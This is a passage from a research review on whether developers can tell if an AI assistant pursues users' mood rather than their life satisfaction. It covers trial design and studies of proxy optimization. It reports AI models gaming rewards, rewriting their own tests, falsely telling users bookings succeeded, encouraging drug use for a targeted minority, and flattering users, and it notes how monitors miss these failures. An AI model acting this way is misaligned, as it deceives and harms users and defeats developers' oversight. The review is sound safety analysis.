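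These figures assume that the survey measures life satisfaction perfectly. If its reliability is only 0.6, as earlier researchers estimated for single questions, random error increases the variance of the answers by two-thirds and raises the number of users needed per group from 7,400 to about 12,300. Developers could reduce this to about 9,300 by using the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for which Kapteyn and colleagues found a reliability of 0.79. Or they could ask the single question both before and after the trial, and adjust for the first answer. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.6, this would remove 36% of the variance and reduce 12,300 to about 7,900.

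### Whether the illustration is realistic

No study has measured s for an AI's advice, but trials of other ways to improve well-being give some idea of it. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis of 419 randomised trials of psychological interventions, such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy. The average effects of nine types of intervention ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 standard deviations. Nine draws from a bell curve typically span about three of its standard deviations, so this range of 0.26 suggests an s of roughly 0.09.

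The effects of everyday advice probably vary less than those of therapy. With s at 0.1, the best of 1,000 pieces of advice would raise life satisfaction by 0.32 standard deviations, more than the average psychological intervention in the meta-analysis (0.27). That seems optimistic for a conversation with a chatbot, since giving up Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.060 standard deviations. If s were 0.05, every sample in the table would have to be four times as large, so the 7,400 would become about 29,500. But an assistant might advise the same person hundreds of times a year, and the effects could add up.

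The Facebook experiment also shows how large an experiment must be to detect a difference of 0.046. The final survey was completed by 17,802 participants, but only 27% of participants were in the deactivation group, so the experiment had about as much statistical power as one with two equal groups of 7,000. The largest experiment of its kind was therefore barely big enough for the case with ρ = 0.7 and 10 actions.

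Recruitment was harder still. Meta, which owns Facebook, invited 10.6 million users, of whom 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 43,249 enrolled, and 19,857 ended up in the main analysis. At that rate, filling two groups of 265,000 would take about 280 million invitations. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, so it could send that many. It would probably need far fewer, because answering a survey is much less trouble than giving up Facebook. A company with 100,000 users could at best detect only the larger differences in the table.

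### The missing comparison group

The calculation assumes that half the users get an AI that pursues life satisfaction. Developers who had such an AI would simply release it.

The developers could try to train a second AI to pursue life satisfaction and compare it with the first. That might work if they had rewarded mood the first time and now rewarded life satisfaction. But if the first AI had learned to pursue mood even though they rewarded life satisfaction, a second AI trained in the same way might well do the same. The trial would then find no difference between the two, and the developers would take this as evidence that the first AI was pursuing life satisfaction.

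Companies usually compare a new model with the old one. Suppose ρ = 0.7 and both models pursue mood, but the old one picks from 10 actions and the new one from 1,000. The new model would raise mood by 0.17 standard deviations more, and life satisfaction by 0.12 more. A trial with 1,100 users per group would probably detect the rise in life satisfaction, and the developers would correctly conclude that the new model was better for their users. But the trial wouldn't show how much better an AI that pursued life satisfaction would have done.

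Developers might be suspicious because mood rose more than life satisfaction. In the model, whichever measure the AI pursues rises more than the other, but only if advice can change both equally easily. If the effects of advice on mood varied one and a half times as much as its effects on life satisfaction, even an AI that pursued life satisfaction would raise mood slightly more. Mood does seem to respond more readily to small changes, such as having the day off, so a larger rise in mood would be only weak evidence that the AI was pursuing it.

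### Effects that take months to appear

A trial that ended after a month would count Dolan's friend as a success, even if she later regretted resigning.

Technology companies have a lot of experience with this problem, although they mostly study product use rather than life satisfaction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The experts agreed that an effect rarely changes direction after that. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the company would have made the same decision about launching a feature after two weeks as after two months.

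The exceptions are worrying because they tend to involve quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking of posts, including the one that penalised clickbait. These users were more active than others by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, the time they spent on the site fell at first but had risen within a year. An AI that improves mood at the expense of life satisfaction looks more like these cases than like a typical Netflix test. The experts also conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies run few long experiments.

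Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep changing a product during a long experiment, so the result reflects several versions. Developers who replaced their model every few months would learn from a two-year trial how the series of models had affected people, but not which of them had done the harm. Keeping one group on the original model throughout would show that model's effects clearly, but by then nobody else would be using it.

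Companies therefore look for early measurements that predict later ones. The experts found it hard to improve on the simplest method, which is to measure the outcome early and assume the effect will persist. For developers who can wait only a month, this suggests asking users about life satisfaction after a month rather than predicting it from mood. They could still miss regrets that take a year to develop.

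### Users who drop out

Long trials also lose people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) completed the second survey. At that rate, a trial that needed 7,400 users per group would have to start with about 20,000. Shorter studies lose fewer people. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, a meta-analysis of chatbot trials, found that 17% of participants dropped out of trials on smartphones.

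Developers can recruit more people to make up for dropouts, but this doesn't correct the bias that arises if the people who leave differ from those who stay. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, about half the participants dropped out, and those who stayed had been 0.20 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives. *Sexual Identity and Birth Cohort Differences in Social Support* also found lower life satisfaction among people who later dropped out. But *Trajectories in life satisfaction before and during COVID-19* found no significant difference between the two groups at any of three points in a German study.

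If both groups in a trial lose the same number of dissatisfied people, the comparison between them is still fair. In the Facebook experiment, the control group lost about two percentage points more of its members than the deactivation group did. If the people who left were 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied than those who stayed, this imbalance would distort the comparison by 0.004. That hardly matters when δ is 0.046, but it is half of the 0.008 that developers would be looking for with ρ = 0.95 and 10 actions. A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

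The bias is much worse if the AI's advice causes people to leave. Suppose the advice lowers life satisfaction by one standard deviation for 5% of users, who then stop using the assistant and ignore its surveys. The true average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, but the survey would show no change. Developers would have to keep surveying people who had quit, as the Character.AI researchers did. Of their 439 returning participants, 108 no longer used chatbots.

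### People who change how they use the scale

Someone can give the same answer twice and mean different things by it. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then rated the same pain at 5 after an extremely painful kidney stone.

Fabian (2021) argues in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* that life satisfaction ratings have this problem too. One of his examples is a study of Tongans who entered a lottery for visas to New Zealand. The winners who moved generally earned much more, yet they placed themselves no higher on a ladder from poorest to richest than people who lost the lottery. When researchers asked where they had stood in Tonga, they put their old position 0.75 rungs below their new one. They apparently thought they were better off, but were now using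 a ladder with richer people at the top.

Fabian also asked 1,328 people to graph their life satisfaction over the past ten years, and to rate on a scale how satisfied they were now and ten years ago. The graph and the ratings clearly conflicted for 13.6% of them. Some drew a steep rise but gave the same rating for both dates, while others drew a rise but gave a lower rating for now. Fabian accepts that this doesn't prove their scales had changed, since some people may have answered carelessly.

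Faulty memory is another possible explanation for the Tongan result. Prati and Senik's *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that people tend to understate how happy they used to be. Fabian replies that bad memory should distort his participants' graphs and their ratings in the same way, so it can't explain why the two conflict.

A meta-analysis of 19 studies of medical patients, which Fabian cites, found that these shifts were generally small and went in both directions. But by convention in psychology, a "small" effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than four times the 0.046 that developers might be looking for.

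Random assignment solves part of the problem, because a shift in how people use the rating scale cancels out if it affects both groups equally. But one AI could shift its users' ratings more than the other does, which is quite possible when users discuss their lives with it. An assistant that often mentioned people in desperate situations might lead users to rate the same life at 7 instead of 6. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, which developers could use to check for this. If the two groups rated the same thing differently after the trial, the assistants had probably changed how users applied the scale.

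### Harm to a minority

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose the advice to resign lowers life satisfaction by half a standard deviation for the 5% of users who are like Dolan's friend, and has no effect on anyone else. The average falls by 0.025 standard deviations, so developers would need about 25,000 users per group to detect it. If everyone else gained about 0.026, the average wouldn't fall, and no sample would be large enough to detect the harm by comparing averages.

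Developers who knew which users to look at would need only 63 people like Dolan's friend in each group, and could find them among about 1,300 ordinary users. Even if they had to check 20 kinds of user and set a stricter standard of evidence to avoid false alarms, about 2,400 per group would be enough.

The Instagram experiment shows that looking at subgroups is useful but risky. Giving up Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three groups, defined by age and sex, were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Earlier experiments were too small to find such a pattern. But Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance.

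Developers usually know their users' ages and often their sex, so they can easily make comparisons like this one. They are much less likely to know which users take pride in a prestigious job that makes them miserable. To find those users, developers would have to ask before the trial began, and they would probably think to ask only if they already suspected that their AI was giving such people the wrong advice.

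## Whether proxy failures in trained AI systems appear gradually or suddenly

Developers wouldn't need enormous trials if they could see how an AI affected people's well-being at every stage of its training. Researchers have a similar advantage in laboratory experiments, where they choose the true objective, train an AI on an imperfect proxy for it and record both scores. Most of these experiments involve code, traffic or chat answers, not well-being, but they show how quickly the two scores can diverge and whether someone who saw only the proxy score could have noticed.

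### Scores that rise and then fall

By 2022, researchers had often seen AI systems overoptimize a proxy, but they had rarely measured how the true score changed along the way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this for language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they instead used the scores of a "gold" reward model, which predicts people's preferences. It had 6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those judgements to serve as proxies.

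They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as the AI in the selection model picks the best of n actions. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores followed these curves:

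gold score after best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score after reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. With best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α ÷ 2β, and the whole gain disappears at twice that distance. But d grows extremely slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that the gain would not disappear until the model had written about 50 billion.

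The decline was also predictable. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then fitted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data held up better. The size of the language model mattered less, since gold scores peaked at almost the same distance for the only two sizes they compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer without gold scores would have seen no sign of the decline.

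The main caveat is that the true score came from another model, the gold model. The experiment doesn't account for that model's own mistakes about what people want, or for delayed effects, such as those of advising someone to resign.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in the true score for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The true score again came from a model, this time GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

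Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and studied how the proxy's training data affects the peak. They proved, for a simplified model, that

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true scores, K is the KL divergence developers allow, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. If K is small, the AI can't move far enough from its original behaviour to find the best answers. If M is small, the proxy can't identify those answers, so further optimization is useless or harmful.

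In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true gain grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well. Under the square-root rule, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested this with human preferences. If the pattern holds there, developers should optimize less when they have less feedback. Life satisfaction ratings that take months to collect would then support less optimization than mood ratings that arrive every evening.

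### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) begins with recommender systems, whose engineers reward clicks or viewing time because users' well-being is hard to measure. Its experiments instead trained larger and larger networks on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a particular size.

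In one traffic simulation, the AI controlled a car joining a highway. The true objective was mainly to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. The average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

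At these thresholds, the proxy reward rose sharply as the true reward dropped. A developer who saw only the proxy would have noticed a jump, but would probably have welcomed it. In another traffic test, the researchers kept the network the same size but let it control acceleration more precisely. The true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have missed the drop.

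The kind of flaw seems to matter. Four of the proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a fall in true reward. The other five either monitored only part of the road or changed which considerations counted, and four of them led to a fall. Nine cases are too few to settle the question, but they support the distinction drawn earlier, in reply to Grace, between giving satisfaction slightly the wrong weight and ignoring it.

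In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation both early in training and at the end, but the AI still sacrificed the true reward for the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether developers could detect bad agents without true scores. Their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that humans had already approved. The researchers measured how often a detector would rate a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector for each of five tests scored between 71% and 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one test, so developers wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. Each test also included only 10 to 23 agents. A more basic problem is that an agent that has improved will also act differently from the approved one.

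### Cheating on coding tests

Much recent work concerns reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Coding is convenient for studying it. An AI rewarded when its program passes some tests can solve the problem or cheat, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. Researchers then use a more complete set of tests to get the true score.

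In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models this way. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 of training and then fell to 12%. Frequent cheating, defined as at least a quarter of solutions in two successive checks, began only around step 164. Between those two steps, more and more programs passed the flawed tests but only partly solved the problem. The pass rate on the complete tests therefore began to fall well before most people would have said the model was cheating.

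They also switched a cheating model to the true score. Within 20 steps, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6%. When they brought back the flawed tests, frequent cheating returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Developers who had corrected a failure once might therefore get much less warning of the next.

Early signs can also disappear. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models could rewrite the tests that determined their reward. For about the first 10 training steps, they tried to cheat this way and failed. They then went back to solving problems honestly, but from about step 25 they cheated successfully. Two models followed this pattern in all five repetitions. A developer who looked at step 20 could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

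Cheating can seem to take over suddenly even if training changes the model at a steady rate. Suppose a model cheats on one answer in 1,000, and each training step raises the odds of cheating by 10% because cheats earn more reward. The share of answers that are cheats stays below 10% for about 50 steps and then passes 90% less than 50 steps later. A developer who read 100 answers at the start would probably find no cheats.

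Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict when cheating would take over during training. They recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were cheats. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach the onset sooner, and its timing varied even between runs with identical settings. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected the timing.

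The onset of cheating could still be predicted fairly well. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for a model with 4 billion. The average error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to find an order of problems that almost doubled how long training could continue before cheating took over. But the simulator is fitted to runs in which a program has labelled every answer as correct, a cheat or neither, and no program could label career advice this way on the day the AI gives it.

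### Simulated people

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) compared two targets for a simulated person's well-being. The person walks around a grid looking for squares that meet five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualization. Each need matters only once the ones below it have been met. Some squares are very attractive but satisfy a need slowly, like a social media feed that holds a lonely person's attention without making them less lonely.

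An algorithm then redesigned the squares for belonging to increase either flourishing (the average number of needs met) or engagement (the time the person spent meeting needs). When it optimized for flourishing, engagement rose too. When it optimized for engagement, both rose at first. Then flourishing fell as the algorithm settled on squares that attracted the person strongly but satisfied them slowly, because these held them longest. Engagement rose in both cases, so a developer couldn't have used it to tell which measure the algorithm was optimizing.

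Lehman calls the results "intuitive, given the assumptions". The simulated person always prefers the more attractive squares and never learns to avoid the disappointing ones, whereas some real people would. The simulation shows how two targets can diverge after rising together, but not how often this happens to real users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, played by other language models that rated the replies. The main model had already received safety training and almost always behaved well. In one of the four settings, users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and gave high ratings when they got it. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking failed.

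Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The booking assistant learned to tell users falsely that their booking had succeeded. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. When only 2% of its users rewarded this, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice.

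The users' ratings rose throughout, so developers could not have seen the problem from the proxy alone. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harm too. In the 2% case, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them than the original model. The developers might have been misled even if they had read the chatbot's written reasoning, which almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user's well-being.

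Reading conversations with users would have been more useful. A random sample of 150 conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with a user from the vulnerable 2%, though the reader would still have had to recognise the harm. Another language model could usually recognise blatant harm but often missed subtler manipulation.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce its harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that a judge model found harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. No real users took part, but the researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of people would reward harmful replies, which seems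 plausible.

### Monitoring the gap

If developers have true scores during training, they can check whether the proxy scores diverge from them. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this with a model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%, mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, which probably cut off the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer.

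Their main monitor was the running correlation between the proxy and the true score, which should be close to 1 for a good proxy. It stayed near 0 and ended at −0.02, correctly showing that lawyerly style had little to do with being right. But because it was low throughout, it didn't show when the model was getting worse. A falling correlation can also be a false alarm, as in the selection model with bell curves.

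Another monitor, the "regret gap", compares how much each score has risen since training began:

regret gap = proxy gain − α × true gain

The constant α puts the two gains on the same scale. Sahoo and Shenk estimated it from the first tenth of training, assuming that the scores would still be moving together. The gap had grown to about 1.1 by the end of training. However, the failure had already begun during that first tenth, when accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476.

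The definition of the true score also hid most of the collapse. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. On the main test set, the average works out at about 0.10 before training and 0.035 after it, a small change for a model that had almost stopped answering. Surveys can hide a decline in the same way when dissatisfied users drop out.

Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a score to detect responses that merely looked authoritative. The score depended mostly on response length, which the proxy rewarded, so after training nearly every response scored near the maximum, whether or not it was correct. A developer who used another mood questionnaire to check an assistant that pursues good mood in its users would have the same problem.

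Developers who detect a decline need a rule for when to stop training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after its true test score falls twice in a row. In simulated runs, this rule caught 99% of the overoptimized ones and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that used only the training loss, the error that the training algorithm tries to reduce, caught 38% and wrongly stopped 25%. Testing more often also saved more computing time in the simulation. Tests after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned time, while tests after every 30% saved less than 1%. The simulation assumed that scores in overoptimized runs would rise and then fall smoothly, so it doesn't show how the rule would handle a sudden failure.

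Testing life satisfaction frequently during training would be very difficult. Suppose developers tested an assistant six times, with 7,400 users each time, the size of one group in the trial described earlier. They would need about 44,000 people willing to take advice from a half-trained model, and would have to wait months for each result. They could pause training for every test, or continue and perhaps learn about a decline only after training had finished.

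Some warning signs require fewer true scores. Beigi and colleagues collected programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem. They regularly asked the model whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the program exploited them. Around step 124, the model began to answer all three questions well for at least 35% of the programs, and frequent cheating began about 40 steps later. The researchers needed true scores for these programs only once, and developers could likewise reuse a set of well-being cases with known outcomes. But the true score had peaked around step 100, so this warning came after the decline had begun.

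*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) looked for a change in what a model was learning without using true scores. It compared the main direction in which training had changed the model's parameters by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. The similarity between the two was about 0.8 in an honest run and roughly 0.2 lower in a cheating run. A developer could calculate this for a well-being assistant, but a change of direction wouldn't reveal what the assistant had started to pursue.

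A language model might also estimate the true score. Lehman gave a language model descriptions of what the simulated person was doing and asked it to judge their personal growth, as defined by Ryff's scale. Its judgments roughly matched whether the person was flourishing. Such estimates would take little time or money, but they would be another proxy, and the assistant might learn to exploit them if developers used them in training.

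### What went with gradual and sudden failure

| Experiment | Proxy | True objective | How the gap grew | Proxy score during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Small reward model | Larger reward model | Gradually | Kept rising |
| Pan and colleagues, glucose | Health risk | Cost to the patient | Gradually, with network size | Kept improving |
| Pan and colleagues, merging | Average speed | Short commutes | Abruptly, at a certain network size | Jumped |
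| Beigi and colleagues | Flawed tests | Complete tests | Gradually, before frequent cheating | Kept rising |
| Lehman | Engagement | Needs met | After both had risen together | Kept rising |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Harmless, honest help | Within a few rounds, then further | Kept rising |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Citations, jargon and length | Correct answers | From early in training | Kept rising |

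Failure tended to be gradual when the AI could exploit the proxy a little at a time, for example by giving slightly overlong answers or choosing an insulin dose slightly more expensive than a patient would choose. It tended to be sudden when a very different strategy scored much better but only a more capable AI could find it, as with the car that never merged. Training that reinforces whatever earns reward can then quickly make the new strategy common.

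The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ranks reward hacks in a way that roughly fits this pattern. The simplest hacks exaggerate surface features such as length or politeness. More capable models fabricate reasoning, manipulate the judge and finally tamper with the tests. A developer might therefore watch a mild, gradual failure for some time and still be unprepared for a sudden one when the model improves.

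An AI that pursued mood instead of life satisfaction could fail gradually or suddenly. It could lower people's expectations a little further with each round of training, or it could discover in a single round that asking for ratings right after a joke raises them. An assistant either advises someone like Dolan's friend to resign or doesn't, but it might give that advice to a few more users after each round. Average life satisfaction would then decline gradually, even though the advice to each of those users changed completely from one version to the next.

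## What studies of AI assistants found about users' well-being

Developers train today's assistants largely on immediate approval, such as raters' choices between answers or users' thumbs-up clicks. People who approve of an answer are rating the answer, not their mood, their life or their sense of purpose, so approval is not one of the three kinds of well-being measure. Dolan's friend might give an assistant a thumbs-up whether it told her to resign, told her to stay, or simply agreed that her boss sounded awful.

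Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, explain that developers rely on users' approval because it is immediate and plentiful, while regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear and companies rarely measure either. So approval is the best real example of a proxy measure that developers have optimized at scale.

Studies of real users can show whether the assistants people like also improve their feelings, their judgements of their lives or their sense of competence, but not which measure an AI is pursuing. Most of the studies below vary an assistant's style or compare people who use AI more with people who use it less. None compares an assistant trained to improve mood with one trained to improve life satisfaction. Most of the randomised trials used models from 2024.

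### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them. The updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

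Before release, OpenAI's new model did well on automated tests of its abilities and personality. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it decided to release the model.

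The rollout finished on a Friday. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. Training had rewarded much the same things, so a model that had become better at winning approval would have passed whether or not its advice was good. The testers' impressions were more useful because they didn't depend on users' approval.

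The episode supports the view that people can notice early when an AI is pursuing the wrong measure, since it happened before AI was extremely capable and a few people noticed something before release. But flattery is visible in a single reply, whereas advice to resign looks normal, so testers might not have noticed anything odd about an assistant that pursued mood instead of life satisfaction. OpenAI also reports no measurements of users' moods, life satisfaction or sense of purpose, so the episode shows that approval diverged from what the company wanted, but does not show that it diverged from well-being.

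### Flattering assistants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in 2026. They first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 AI models questions from people seeking advice. The models endorsed what the person had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

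In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering assistant. Those who used the flattering assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

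In this study, approval and a probable component of well-being moved in opposite directions after a single conversation. Good relationships are one of Ryff's six scales, and people who won't apologise may end up with worse ones. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after the chat, not what later happened to their relationships, and some people may be better off not apologising.

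Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Over three weeks, those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. All three assistants were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

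People felt better after talking to the flattering assistant than after talking to the other two, and they found it more helpful and felt more understood. By the end of the trial, however, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had used the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with other people. General emotional well-being did not differ between the groups, but with roughly 340 people in each, the trial could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

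People with the neutral assistant felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering assistant the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues think effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, an assistant can lower an evaluative score without making anything else in a person's life worse, and it could raise one by lowering people's standards.

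The result needs some caution because Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure social satisfaction but classed it as exploratory. They also chose topics on which flattery was likely to do damage, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who relied on users' preferences would therefore have released the assistant that left people less satisfied with their friends.

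### Assistants that act like friends

An assistant can also win approval by being warm, telling jokes and talking about its supposed feelings. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people. They made five versions of the model Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. They also varied the topic, with some people discussing personal and emotional matters and others discussing government policy.

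In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the relationship-seeking versions were still ahead, but by only 4 points, as people had grown tired of them and come to like the others more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers use in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

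The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly. Over the month, mood after a conversation averaged 2.5 points higher than with the cold versions. This benefit shrank too, and the reported trends imply that it roughly halved over the 20 sessions.

Attachment persisted even as enjoyment faded. People who used the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points, and more desire for future AI companionship, by about 6 points. This sadness grew over the month, especially in the final week, when people were about to lose access. For 23% of participants, sadness increased while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence, and estimate that a warm version produced one extra case for every 23 people who used it instead of a cold one.

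After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and a short well-being questionnaire. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This unusually precise estimate rules out an average effect much larger than the loss of 0.046 calculated earlier for an AI that picks from 10 actions with an effect correlation of 0.7. The warm versions also showed no clear effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connections.

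The topic mattered slightly more. People who had discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who had discussed policy. A second trial, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation each, suggests that talking about policy helped, while talking about feelings neither helped nor harmed. But people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

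People liked the moderately warm version most and were put off by the most extreme one. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 model approaching the level people liked most. Developers may have caused this trend by training on preferences from single conversations, although there are other possible explanations. A developer who trained a model this way would see strong first impressions and slightly better moods, but would have to measure well-being weeks later to find that it had not improved.

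### Advice that people follow

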